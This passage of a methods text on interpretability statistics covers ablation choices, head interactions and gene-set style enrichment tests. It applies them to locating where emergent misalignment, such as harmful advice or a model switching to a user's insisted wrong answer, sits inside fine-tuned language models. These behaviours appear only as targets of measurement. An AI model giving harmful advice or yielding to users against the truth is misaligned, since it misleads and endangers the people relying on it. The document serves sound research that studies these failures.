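Even within one network, a label can become outdated during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked the induction heads of three models with about a billion parameters through pretraining. All three models learned to continue repeated patterns early on, but the heads responsible changed later. The early and final sets of heads overlapped by only 29 to 33 percent, counting shared heads as a fraction of all heads in either set. In one model, OLMoE, the two strongest early heads scored 165 and 156 on the study's measure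 of selectivity, but only 3 and 1 by the end of training.

Some attention heads change function during training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found that many function-vector heads, which carry information about the task in a prompt, start out as induction heads. Their induction scores then decline as their new function develops. The study found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

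Both studies describe pretraining, which changes a network far more than a short round of fine-tuning. There is less evidence on fine-tuning. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) reports that useful heads may move to later layers when researchers fine-tune a model on copying tasks. A label from before fine-tuning is therefore a reasonable first guess, but the researcher should recheck it afterwards.

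### Whether a head does what its label says

Researchers often assign a role to an attention head when removing it damages performance on a task, its activity contains information about the task, and restoring its original activity repairs the damage. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) added a harder test. If a head's activity carries an instruction such as "add", copying that activity into a prompt that asks for subtraction should make the model add.

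Quirke looked for heads that mattered for arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One head in Qwen2.5-7B looked like a strong candidate for clock arithmetic. Restoring its activity while the model read the prompt repaired 82 percent of the damage from removing it. But a control showed that the head carried something general about the prompt, not the instruction to add. Copying its activity from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them raised the log-probability of the answer to the addition problem by 1.21. When both prompts asked for the same operation, the same kind of copying produced a rise of 1.34.

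No head in the study passed the transfer test cleanly. Quirke ran the full test in only about 8 of the 15 model-task combinations, with small sets of prompts. The method detected a transferable instruction in some other settings, but none of them matched the case of a real attention head overriding an explicit request. The heads may therefore have carried an instruction that the test could not detect.

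A family's name should describe what the researcher measured. "Heads whose removal lowers accuracy on clock arithmetic" is a safe description, but "addition heads" implies a specific function. These heads passed three common checks, which did not show that they had that function.

### What ready-made names can and cannot do

A shared set of names would make it easier to study the same component in different networks. Flyvis, a model of a fly's visual system, has such a set. Its developers copied its wiring from maps of real fly brains, trained its remaining parameters to estimate motion, and released 50 trained versions. All 50 have the same 604 classes of connection, each named after the two cell types it joins, so a researcher can remove the same class from every version. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) removed each of the 604 classes separately in ten versions.

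Cells with the same name can have different roles in different models. In real flies, eight subtypes of motion-detecting cell each prefer a known direction. Across the 50 models, 190 of the 400 simulated subtypes (eight per model) preferred a direction within 45 degrees of the correct one. Random preferences would have given about 100, so the shared wiring made the biological roles more likely but did not determine them.

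Dhawan also tested a pre-specified family, the cell types that anatomists had already identified as the fly's motion pathway. Dhawan switched off all other types and checked whether the eight subtypes still responded selectively to the direction of motion. The pathway was usually far from sufficient, as at least six of the eight subtypes stayed selective in only 4 of the 50 models. But it did clearly better than chance. Random sets of the same size, which kept the same 21 input and motion-detecting types, almost always scored zero, and in 35 models the pathway beat all 20 random sets drawn for comparison.

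A free search found a sufficient set of cell types in each of 25 models, but only one of the cell types it added was in all 25 sets. A finding from one trained network may therefore not hold in another, even when both have identical wiring and every part has a name.

Labels can also mislead by drawing attention to the components that have them. Kendiukhov studied Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. Researchers can label its autoencoder features using gene databases. Earlier work traced the effects of only 30 features per layer, chosen from those with the best labels. Kendiukhov instead removed each of the 4,065 active features in one layer in turn and counted how many features in later layers changed.

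Eight of the 20 features with the widest influence had no label. That is 40 percent, close to the 46 percent of all features in the layer that had none, so having a label was almost unrelated to how influential a feature was. A researcher who drew her families only from labelled features would have missed these eight. Kendiukhov measured influence on other features, not on the model's final prediction, so these eight may not be the most important for any particular behaviour.

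### Working without a catalogue

The easiest remedy is to label one base model and test only models fine-tuned from it. This suits emergent misalignment because the labels come from a model that does not yet show the harmful behaviour. The method assumes that fine-tuning leaves most components' roles unchanged. Researchers can check this by rerunning the labelling rules on the fine-tuned model with harmless text and reporting how many components still qualify for their labels. If few do, the old labels no longer describe the model being tested. The results also apply only to models that share this base, since *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) notes that earlier work found different circuits for the same task in different model families.

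The same approach can work for feature dictionaries. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) compared the features of a model that handles images and text with the base features of the same number. When the researchers retrained the dictionary with a new seed and data order, 84 percent of features kept a similarity of at least 0.9 with the feature of the same number. Independently trained dictionaries have no common order, so the runs probably shared a starting point. Starting each new dictionary from the base one keeps the numbering stable but also carries over the base dictionary's gaps, and behaviour that fine-tuning adds may have no feature of its own.

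Another option is to freeze the labelling rule and let the list of components vary. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) gives a rule for induction heads that is precise enough to copy. The model reads 50 random tokens twice in a row. A head's score is the average attention that tokens in the second copy pay to the token that came next the first time. The researchers sort the heads by score and set the size of the family to

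*K* = max(min(*K*<sub>elbow</sub>, *K*<sub>0.1</sub>), *K*<sub>0.3</sub>)

where *K*<sub>elbow</sub> is the rank at which the curve of sorted scores bends most sharply, and the other two terms are the numbers of heads that score above 0.1 and 0.3. If the curve bends after 12 heads, 20 heads score above 0.1 and five score above 0.3, the family has 12 members. If the curve bends after three, it has five. The study applied the same rule to each model before and after fine-tuning.

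A frozen rule assumes that the score means the same thing in every model. It also assumes that a head's behaviour on random tokens reflects what it does on real text, but a head could pass the rule and do something quite different in a conversation. The number of heads that pass also varies between models, so the researcher has to draw new random sets of matching size for each model. The plan for 576 heads avoids this by always taking the top 16, but it would label 16 heads as "copying heads" even in a model that had only five.

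Researchers can also run two models on the same texts, pair the components whose activity is most similar, and carry labels over from one model to the other. For two dictionaries of the same model, they can compare feature directions instead. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average similarity between features and their best matches, the share of features for which this similarity exceeds 0.7, and the share that also pass Paulo and Belrose's stricter test.

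Matching assumes that components with similar activity have similar functions, which Quirke's results give reason to doubt. Poor matches are also easy to miss, because an algorithm that pairs features one to one gives every feature a partner, however poor the match, as it did with the Supreme Court feature. The researcher therefore has to set a minimum similarity in advance and report how many components fall below it. As with any labelling rule, the texts used for matching should contain no harmful prompts.

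Whichever method she uses, she can report how much of the network has no label and how much of the harmful behaviour runs through that part. In the plan for 576 heads, the 496 heads outside the five families, whose effects she also measures, make up 86 percent of the total. If they account for 86 percent of the total movement in the harm score, their effect is proportional to their number. If they account for 95 percent, the five families together carry less than their proportional share, and most of the behaviour runs through heads she has not described. This check assumes that the labels are useful, since she could reduce the unlabelled share to nothing by accepting labels as loose as "punctuation or short words". She should therefore report the accuracy of the labels next to the unlabelled share.

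## Measuring the behaviour and each component's effect on it

Once the researcher has fixed and labelled her families, she can run the harmful prompts. She needs a score for how harmful the model's behaviour is, and a way to remove one component and score the model again. Her choice of score and removal method affects which components appear to matter.

### Two scores for the same behaviour

The most direct method, as in the earlier examples, is to have a judge count the model's harmful answers. This measures the behaviour people care about, but it is slow and noisy. If 20 percent of 600 answers are harmful, that share has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and a single head's effect may well be smaller. A judge can also mistake damage for improvement. If removing a head makes the model write gibberish, a judge who looks only for harm will count fewer harmful answers, so the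 judge must also score coherence.

The other method compares how likely the model is to give a particular harmful answer and a particular harmless one. For a prompt *x*, the score is

*S*(*x*) = log *P*(harmful answer | *x*) − log *P*(harmless answer | *x*)

The difference between two answers' log-probabilities is often called the margin. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Longer answers therefore tend to score lower, so the two answers should have the same number of tokens. If each answer is one token, the margin equals the difference between their logits. An answer may also have several spellings. In a study of how models judge statements true or false, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) averaged the logits of up to five forms of each word, such as "true", "True" and "TRUE", before subtracting.

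The margin needs no sampling and responds to small changes. It would suit the plan for 576 heads because each user insists on one particular wrong answer, which the researcher can compare with the right one.

The two scores diverge when the model rarely writes either of the chosen answers. Suppose the harmful answer has a probability of 0.02 and the harmless one 0.01. The margin is 0.69 in favour of harm, yet the model writes something else, perhaps a refusal, 97 percent of the time. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, found this problem on simple language tasks. In 16 of 20 reinforcement-learning settings, answers sampled from the models matched the target less than 1 percent of the time on average. But before training, the models ranked the right answer above a few alternatives 76 percent of the time across the settings.

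They can also disagree because the margin covers only the wording the researcher chose. Removing a head might leave the first word of an answer unchanged but stop the model from adding dangerous instructions three sentences later. A margin based on the first word would not reflect this change, even though a judge would notice it. The margin can also fall a long way without changing any answer, if the harmful answer started far ahead.

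A researcher can measure many small effects with the margin and confirm the largest ones with judged answers. She should first check, on separate prompts, that the margin is higher where the intact model's free answers are harmful.

### Four ways to take out a component

The effect of component *i* is the average change in score when the researcher takes it out:

*E*<sub>*i*</sub> = average over prompts of [*S*(*x*) − *S*<sub>−*i*</sub>(*x*)]

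Here *S*<sub>−*i*</sub>(*x*) is the score with the component's activity replaced. The effect is positive if the component was adding to the harm and negative if it was reducing it. The size of the effect depends on what replaces the activity.

Zero ablation, which sets a component's activity to zero, tests whether the behaviour depends on that component at all. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average, and zero ablation removes both. However, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out, there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value.

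Suppose a neuron has an activity of 3 on a harmful prompt and 1 on a harmless version of the same prompt. Switching it to the harmless value would lower it by 2, but setting it to zero lowers it by 3, beyond its value on either prompt. Ahmad and colleagues express this as a dose,

λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

where *v* is the value the researcher sets, *m* is the midpoint between the two activities, and Δ is the activity on the partner prompt minus the activity on the current one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 puts it at the midpoint, and −1 gives it the partner prompt's value. In the example, zeroing gives a dose of −2 on the harmful prompt and +2 on the harmless one. It overshoots the swap in the first case and exaggerates the neuron's normal signal in the second. The researcher has chosen neither dose.

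Replacing a component's activity with its average, called mean ablation, tests whether the behaviour depends on how the component varies between prompts. In the example, the average over both prompts is 2, so the dose is 0 on each. On a real dataset, Ahmad and colleagues found that mean ablation was neutral overall but not for individual pairs, because pairs with similar activities received large doses. If fine-tuning makes a head push towards harm equally on every prompt, the average over those prompts includes the whole push, so the measured effect is zero. Taking the average from the model before fine-tuning avoids this problem.

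Resample ablation replaces a component's activity with its activity from another prompt, to test whether the behaviour depends on whatever differs between the two prompts. As an artefact, content from the other prompt can leak into the answer. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested a published circuit that completes descriptions of Python functions, replacing everything outside the circuit with activity from other functions. In seven of the ten worst cases, the replacement came from the same function, which had a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word was not in the prompt under test. Averaging over many replacement prompts reduces the influence of any one of them.

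For a fine-tuned model, the researcher can also replace a component's activity with the base model's activity on the same text. This tests whether the harm depends on how fine-tuning changed that activity. The replacement disturbs the model less than zeroing does if fine-tuning changed little, but it shows no effect for a component that the harmful behaviour needs but whose activity fine-tuning did not change.

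A researcher using base-model replacement can also credit the wrong component. If fine-tuning alters layer 5, the heads in layer 20 receive different input, and their activity changes even if their own weights do not. Restoring their base-model activity then undoes a change that began in layer 5. The researcher can check for this by restoring the heads' base-model weights instead, which leaves the change from layer 5 in place. For free-form answers, the base model also has to process the harmful text that the fine-tuned model has written so far. The base model would rarely write such text, so its activity there may be unusual.

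Sometimes the choice of replacement makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that learns from examples in its prompt to give sums that are one too high. When the researchers replaced the activity of a group of attention heads, the model gave the ordinary sum every time, whether the replacement was zero, the average activity or the activity from a prompt with normal sums.

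In other cases, the choice of replacement determines the result. Makou and colleagues found that circuits worked slightly better on the band of rare or common tokens they came from when tested with resample ablation, and this advantage was statistically significant in every model. It was not significant in any model under mean ablation, and under zero ablation it vanished and reversed in two models. Senthil Kumar found that circuits for completing Python descriptions worked under resample ablation, but under mean ablation they fell to zero accuracy in two models and kept 92 percent in a third. Reporting results for a second replacement alongside the one named in the plan shows how much the finding depends on that choice.

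### An audit of 144 heads

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested how easily such measurements go wrong. GPT-2 small read four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang made 200 examples of this copying task, using half to find the attention heads that mattered most and the other half to evaluate those heads. Simple addition problems served as an unrelated task.

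The first problem was a programming error that Huang found in existing code. Researchers usually ablate a head with a hook, a piece of code that changes a network's activity while it runs. In GPT-2 small, each head produces 64 numbers. The layer joins the outputs of its 12 heads into a list of 768 numbers, then multiplies the list by a matrix that mixes them. The faulty hook zeroed 64 numbers after this mixing, so it removed an arbitrary part of every head's output instead of the whole output of one head.

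Huang ran both the faulty hook and a corrected one, which acts before the mixing, on all 144 heads. The two sets of effects were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their five most important heads did not overlap. The faulty code runs without an error and returns plausible numbers. A simple safeguard, which Huang used, is to test before the experiment that the hook changes only the chosen head's output.

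Accuracy was also a poor score. The model got none of the addition problems right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy further. It got 99.5 percent of the copying problems right, so an ablation could weaken its copying considerably without changing any answers. The log-probability of the correct answer could rise or fall on both tasks. It averaged −0.83 for copying (a probability of about 44 percent) and −7.44 for addition (about 1 in 1,700). Counting harmful answers has the same limits as accuracy. If a model gives dangerous advice on 1 percent of prompts, removing a head that contributes to the harm can barely lower the count.

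With the corrected hook and log-probability as the score, the ranking of heads was stable, with a correlation of 0.974 between the two halves of the data. The five heads with the largest effects in the first half lowered the log-probability by an average of 0.412 in the second half, which cuts the probability of the right word by about a third. Random sets of five heads lowered it by an average of 0.029, and sets from the same layers by 0.051. None of the 1,000 sets of either kind had as large an effect as the chosen heads, which gives a p-value of 0.001.

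Removing the heads also hurt addition, by about two-thirds as much, so this result did not show that they were specialised for copying. Their extra effect on copying was 0.139 (p = 0.078 against random sets). Huang then committed to a single larger run with 500 examples per task. Removing the heads again did more damage than removing either kind of random set, but the extra effect on copying shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the same procedure did find a specific effect (p = 0.001).

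Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the damage may come from activations that never occurred in training. Huang also grouped the five heads post hoc, though he evaluated them on held-out data. A study of harmful behaviour could easily repeat the pattern by finding a family that affects dangerous advice because it affects answers of any kind.

Huang also removed the heads one at a time. The figure of 0.412 is the average of five separate effects and does not measure the effect of removing all five together.

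### Two heads that each seem to do nothing

Suppose that heads A and B can each carry a user's wrong answer to the output without the other. The model switches to the wrong answer on 40 percent of questions if at least one head is working, and on 5 percent if neither is. Removing either head alone has no effect because the other still works, but removing both lowers the rate by 35 points. A researcher who measured the effect of removing each head alone and added up the results would wrongly conclude that these heads have nothing to do with the behaviour.

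If both heads are necessary, adding up the single effects gives the opposite error:

| | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Switching with both heads | 40% | 40% |
| With A removed | 40% | 5% |
| With B removed | 40% | 5% |
| With both removed | 5% | 5% |
| Sum of the single effects | 0 points | 70 points |
| Joint effect | 35 points | 35 points |

The interaction between two components is their joint effect minus the sum of their single effects. Here the interaction is +35 points if either head is enough and −35 if both are needed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls the first arrangement an OR gate and the second an AND gate, and uses the term ADDER gate for components whose effects add up.

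The researcher can divide the joint effect fairly by averaging each head's effect over every order of removal. In the first case, A's effect is 0 if she removes it first and 35 if she removes it after B, so its average is 17.5. The same holds for B, and the two averages add up to 35. The second case gives the same averages. For large families, the researcher can test only a sample of the possible orders.

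### Backups and counterweights in a real circuit

The name circuit in GPT-2 small contains something close to the first arrangement. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a starting margin of 2.57 between the right name and the wrong one. Removing the three main name movers lowered the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their contribution. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the single effects.

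To find such backups, they measured every other head's effect in the intact model and again after removing the name movers, then ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. This ranking placed a documented backup above another randomly chosen head 94 percent of the time. The best method they tested that used only the intact model did so 67 percent of the time. The growth ranking was much less precise in twelve tests on several kinds of head, where the growth in a head's effect had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with the amount of repair that head carried out.

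Ahmad and colleagues argue that many such heads are counterweights, which already oppose the main signal in the intact model, rather than backups that switch on only when another component fails. When the signal weakens, their opposition weakens too, which looks like repair. In four larger models, Ahmad and colleagues weakened the main signal in steps and measured 81 parts of the network downstream of it. The contributions of 68 changed roughly linearly with the signal, and 52 of those were counterweights. A backup's contribution should instead stay flat and then jump. In the name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test also changed roughly linearly, and all seven were counterweights.

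Their main evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer, and the name circuit may contain both kinds of head. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found some heads that oppose the name movers and do so less when the name movers are removed, and others that had no large negative effect before the removal but began to help afterwards. With either kind, the effects of removing one component at a time are misleading. Suppose a head adds 2 to the margin and a counterweight subtracts half of whatever the head adds, leaving a margin of 1. Removing only the head lowers the margin by 1 and removing only the counterweight raises it by 1, so the single effects add up to zero, but removing both lowers the margin by 1.

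Interactions also make it hard to state what share of a behaviour a family accounts for. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) replaced the activity of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with activity from prompts that used three unrelated names. This lowered the margin by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads of the name circuit lowered it by roughly 4.7, so by this measure the circuit accounts for almost 130 percent of the total effect.

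They also show that interactions tend to be smaller when the two prompts are more alike. In a grammar task whose prompts differ by a single word, removing heads and restoring them ranked the heads almost identically, with a correlation of 0.996. In the name task with unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. A researcher who uses activity from another prompt should therefore change as little of the prompt as possible.

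### Interactions in very small circuits

Senthil Kumar's study trains models to use fewer connections, which makes it possible to check whether interactions disappear in a small enough circuit. The method cuts the connections with the smallest estimated effect, trains a small add-on to the model until the remaining connections reproduce the original output, and repeats. In 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, the final circuit was smaller than the one that the best standard search found in the unmodified model, and on average it was about eight times smaller.

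Senthil Kumar found that removing a whole circuit lowered accuracy from 100 percent to zero on a task that required continuing a repeated pattern, while removing the same number of random connections lowered it only to 96 percent. But only 12 percent of the connections in a typical circuit for this task lowered accuracy by 5 points or more when removed individually. This may be partly due to redundancy and partly because accuracy is insensitive near 100 percent, as Huang described.

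Senthil Kumar then removed connections in pairs, in 169,476 ablations across 48 training runs. Every circuit, including those with only three connections, contained at least one pair whose joint effect differed from the sum of its single effects. The median number of partners with which a connection interacted in this way was 7.4. This figure must come from larger circuits, since a connection in a circuit of three has at most two possible partners.

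In 87 percent of the strong interactions, removing both connections had a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, whereas backups would produce a larger one. According to the study, removing one connection can eliminate much of the margin, leaving little for the second removal to reduce. Adding up single effects would therefore usually overstate the importance of such pairs, though in the name circuit it hides the importance of the backups. The proportion may differ for harmful behaviour in an ordinary model, because the study used harmless tasks and models retrained to perform each task with few connections.

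In the plan for 576 heads, a joint effect much larger than the sum of the single effects would suggest that some heads in a family act as backups for others in it. Measuring all 120 pairs in a family of 16 would identify the backups and would take 72,000 runs of the model.

Joint removal does not help if the backup head is outside the family. If head A is a copying head and head B belongs to no family, B can still carry the user's answer after all the copying heads are removed. The researcher can look for such heads with Gong and colleagues' method, which involves removing the family and measuring each of the other 560 heads again. This takes about 336,000 runs. Any heads she finds this way are identified post hoc, so she cannot add them to the pre-specified family.

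## Computing concentration and choosing the null hypothesis

The researcher now has a measured effect for every component and a fixed list of families. To find out whether a family's effects are unusually large, she has to decide what to compare them with and which statistic to use. Geneticists who test gene sets face the same decisions, and they disagree about what to compare a set with.

### Two null hypotheses

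A statistical test measures how poorly the data fit a null hypothesis, the claim that the effect under study is absent. *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets* (Goeman and Bühlmann, 2007) sorts gene-set tests by their null hypothesis. In a *self-contained* test, the null is that no gene in the set differs in activity between two groups, for example patients and healthy people. In a *competitive* test, the null is that genes in the set differ no more often than genes outside it. For a family of attention heads, the self-contained null is that no head in the family affects the harmful behaviour, and the competitive null is that heads in the family affect it no more than other heads do.

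These tests can give opposite answers. Suppose all 144 heads in a network contribute equally to harmful advice, and each head's real effect is as large as the noise in its measurement. By the formula given earlier for family size, the combined effect of any 12 heads is 12/√12, or about 3.5, standard deviations above zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0003. Allowing for noise, about 97 percent of families of 12 would pass a self-contained test at the usual threshold of 0.05. Yet each family carries only 12/144 of the behaviour, so the behaviour isn't concentrated in any of them.

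This problem also arises in genetics. Thomas, Gohlke and colleagues (2009), in *Choosing the right path*, recommend the competitive null when a treatment affects genes throughout the system, because randomly chosen gene sets can then be significant in a self-contained test. *Drug enrichment and discovery from schizophrenia genome-wide association results* reports competitive p-values for much the same reason.

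Language models probably need the competitive null even more. All the heads write into the same residual stream, so removing almost any of them shifts the output a little, and a researcher with enough prompts can detect that shift. In Huang's audit of GPT-2 small, randomly chosen heads also had a small effect on average. Claiming that a behaviour concentrates in a family means comparing that family with the rest of the network, which requires a competitive test.

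A self-contained test is still useful as a preliminary check on all the heads together. If the full set has no detectable effect on the harm score, the researcher has no measured effect to divide among families.

### An objection to competitive tests

Goeman and Bühlmann recommend self-contained tests. Their main objection to competitive tests is that they usually calculate p-values by treating genes as if they were a random sample. A small p-value then suggests that the result would hold for a new sample of genes in the same patients. But biologists who repeat an experiment measure the same genes in new patients, so they want to know whether the result would hold for new patients.

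The urn model also assumes that genes vary independently. Goeman and Bühlmann simulated 10,000 genes in 20 people, in 100 sets of 100 genes, with no real effects. At a threshold of 0.001, a competitive test should wrongly flag at most one set in 1,000. When the correlation between genes in the same set was 0.5, it flagged 49 in 1,000. Genes with similar functions tend to vary together, so the sets that biologists most want to test are the most likely to produce false positives.

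Both complaints apply to networks in a modified form. A researcher who repeats the experiment tests the same heads on new prompts. Copying heads may all react to the same few unusual prompts, so the errors in their measured effects may be correlated. If she compares a family only with random sets of heads, she learns how unusual the family is on these prompts but may be too confident that it would stand out on others.

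She can keep the competitive null and account for her choice of prompts separately. After comparing the family with random sets, she draws 600 questions at random from her original 600, allowing repeats, and recalculates the comparison from the saved effects, which requires no new runs of the model. Doing this 1,000 times shows how much the result depends on which questions she happened to use. If the family's lead over other heads disappears in many of the 1,000 samples, a small p-value against random sets is weak evidence of concentration.

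In a competitive test, a gain in one family's share also counts against the other families. Suppose copying heads carry 60 percent of a behaviour and opinion heads carry 6 percent, with 12 heads in each family and 144 in the network. The opinion heads carry less than their equal share of 8.3 percent. But among the 132 heads outside the copying family, which share the remaining 40 percent, they carry about 1.65 times their equal share. The researcher can report this comparison as a secondary result if she says that it excludes the copying heads.

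### Share of the total effect

The simplest measure of concentration divides a family's share of the effect by its share of the components:

*C* = (Σ<sub>*i* in family</sub> |*E*<sub>*i*</sub>| / Σ<sub>all *i*</sub> |*E*<sub>*i*</sub>|) / (*m* / *N*)

Here *E*<sub>*i*</sub> is the effect of removing component *i*, *m* is the number of components in the family and *N* is the number in the network. A *C* of 1 means the family's share of the total effect equals its share of the components. The 12 heads that accounted for 22 percent of the movement in the first section have a *C* of 2.6. The highest possible value is *N*/*m*, which is 12 for a family of 12 heads out of 144.

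The vertical bars mean that the formula ignores the direction of each effect. Without them, opposing effects would cancel in the total and could inflate a family's share. For example, if some heads add 10 points to the harm score and others subtract 9, the net total is 1 point, and a family that adds 2 points appears to carry 200 percent of the behaviour. But ignoring direction also prevents a researcher from testing whether the family raises or lowers the score as predicted. The plan for 576 heads avoids both problems because its primary outcome is a sum of signed effects.

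Ignoring the direction of effects also counts noise as effect, since a head that does nothing still gets a measured effect above zero. Suppose a family of 12 heads carries the entire behaviour, with each head's effect twice the noise, and the other 132 heads do nothing. The family's expected share of the total measured effect is only about 19 percent. Using four times as many prompts would halve the noise but raise this share to only about 31 percent, when the true share is 100 percent. *C* is therefore useful for comparing sets measured on the same prompts, but it is a poor estimate of how much of the behaviour a family carries.

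### Six heads among the strongest twenty

A common alternative is to count how many of a family's members rank among the strongest components. Suppose a researcher names 12 copying heads in advance, measures all 144 heads and finds that six of the 12 are among the 20 with the largest effects.

| | Among the strongest 20 | Not among them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying heads | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Other heads | 14 | 118 | 132 |
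| Total | 20 | 124 | 144 |

If membership of the family had nothing to do with strength, she would expect 20 × 12/144 = 1.67 copying heads among the strongest 20. She found 3.6 times as many. The hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, gives the probability of finding at least *k* family members among the strongest *K*:

*P*(*X* ≥ *k*) = Σ<sub>*j* ≥ *k*</sub> C(*m*, *j*) C(*N* − *m*, *K* − *j*) / C(*N*, *K*)

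C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With *N* = 144, *m* = 12, *K* = 20 and *k* = 6, the probability is about 0.0019.

This figure depends on where she draws the line between strong and weak heads. Suppose the 12 copying heads are in positions 2, 5, 8, 11, 15, 19, 34, 52, 71, 90, 112 and 137 in the ranking. Other cut-offs would have given her much weaker results:

| Cut-off | Copying heads above it | Expected number | p-value |
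|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 10 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.038 |
| Strongest 20 | 6 | 1.67 | 0.0019 |
| Strongest 40 | 7 | 3.33 | 0.020 |

A researcher who tried all three cut-offs and reported the smallest p-value would overstate the evidence. She has to fix the cut-off in her plan or use a statistic that doesn't need one.

Gene set enrichment analysis, the method that Subramanian and colleagues proposed, uses a running sum. *A general modular framework for gene set enrichment analysis* sets out the calculation. The researcher goes down the whole ranking from the top, adding to the sum whenever she meets a member of the family and subtracting whenever she meets a non-member. The enrichment score is the sum's largest distance from zero. After *l* positions, the sum is

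*R*(*l*) = Σ<sub>members up to *l*</sub> |*E*<sub>*i*</sub>|<sup>*w*</sup> / Σ<sub>all members</sub> |*E*<sub>*i*</sub>|<sup>*w*</sup> − (non-members up to *l*) / (*N* − *m*)

The weight *w* determines how much more a strong member counts than a weak one. *SomaModules* lists 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 as the usual values. With *w* = 0, each copying head in the example adds 1/12 and every other head subtracts 1/132. The sum reaches its peak of 6/12 − 13/132 = 0.40 at position 19, after six copying heads and 13 others. The chance of a peak at least this high in a random ranking is about 0.03, by a standard approximation.

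That is much weaker evidence than 0.0019, although the ranking is the same. The running sum covers every cut-off, so its p-value allows for the chance that one of them would look significant by luck. It also uses the full ranking, including the copying heads near the bottom. If the researcher ranks heads from the one that adds most to the harm to the one that reduces it most, the direction of the peak also shows whether the family tends to promote the behaviour or suppress it.

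With any of these statistics, one powerful component can make its whole family look important. *Powerful gene set analysis in GWAS with the Generalized Berk-Jones statistic* (Sun, Hui and colleagues, 2019) discusses a breast cancer analysis that tested about 4,000 gene sets. Only 182 of them contained the gene FGFR2, but 86 of the top 100 did. One of the sets containing FGFR2 was for ear development, and it had very little association with breast cancer once that gene was left out.

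Sun and colleagues recommend retesting each gene set without its strongest gene, and then without its strongest three. In the copying-heads example, removing the strongest head leaves five of the remaining 11 among the strongest 19 (p ≈ 0.007). Removing the strongest three leaves three of nine among the strongest 17 (p ≈ 0.08). This comparison is slightly biased against the family, because only the family loses its strongest members, but it shows that the result does not depend on a single head.

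When the components are connections, the researcher can count them in the same way. *NEAT* (Signorelli, Vinciotti and Wit, 2016) tests whether one group of genes sends more connections to another than expected by chance. In its example network of 15 connections, group B sends out four, and three of these reach group C. Four of the network's 15 connections reach C, so the expected number from B to C is 4 × 4/15 = 1.07, and the p-value is 0.03. An interpretability researcher could take the strongest connections in a network and test whether unusually many run from copying heads to opinion heads.

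### When the layer explains the result

The p-value of 0.0019 assumes that any set of 12 heads was equally likely to form the family. But copying heads may sit mostly in a few layers, and those layers may matter for reasons unrelated to copying.

Suppose the network has 12 layers of 12 heads, and 14 of the 20 strongest heads are in layers 9 and 10. Nine of the copying heads are also in these two layers, including all six of the strong ones. Choosing nine heads at random from the 24 in layers 9 and 10 would give 9 × 14/24 = 5.25 strong heads on average, and choosing three from the other 120 would add 3 × 6/120 = 0.15. The expected number is therefore 5.4 instead of 1.67, and the chance of finding six or more is about 0.47, so the copying heads show no clear concentration beyond what their layers would explain.

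The behaviour in this example concentrates in layers 9 and 10. If the researcher named those layers as a family in her plan, she can report that result. But she has no evidence that copying heads matter more than their neighbours.

She can take account of several such properties at once with a regression, which estimates how much each one contributes to the size of a head's effect:

|*E*<sub>*i*</sub>| = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>*F*<sub>*i*</sub> + γ<sub>layer(*i*)</sub> + β<sub>2</sub> log *A*<sub>*i*</sub> + error

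*F*<sub>*i*</sub> is 1 for heads in the family and 0 for the rest, γ lets the average differ between layers, and *A*<sub>*i*</sub> is the typical size of the head's output. β<sub>1</sub> is then the extra effect of a head in the family compared with a head outside it that is in the same layer and has equally large output. The competitive null is that β<sub>1</sub> is zero or less. *MAGMA*, a method for genetic data, runs its competitive test this way, correcting for properties such as gene size. Its self-contained test uses only the genes in the set and tests whether their average association is above zero.

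The size of a head's output is worth including because removing a head with large output tends to disturb the network more, whatever the head does. But correcting for it can hide a real finding. If fine-tuning makes a model harmful by amplifying the output of its copying heads, their large output is part of how they cause the harm. The researcher can reduce this risk by measuring output size on harmless text before fine-tuning. Correcting for layer fails if a family contains every head in its layers, because the regression then has no other heads in those layers to compare the family with.

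The statistics so far add up or rank the effects of single removals, so they miss any behaviour that backup heads restore after a removal. To detect such behaviour, the researcher removes the whole family at once and compares the drop in the harm score with the drops from removing random sets that match the family in size, layers and any other property she wants to rule out. The p-value is again the share of sets, including the family itself, whose removal lowers the score at least as much as removing the family does. This measures the family's effect as a group most directly, but each random set requires its own runs of the model.

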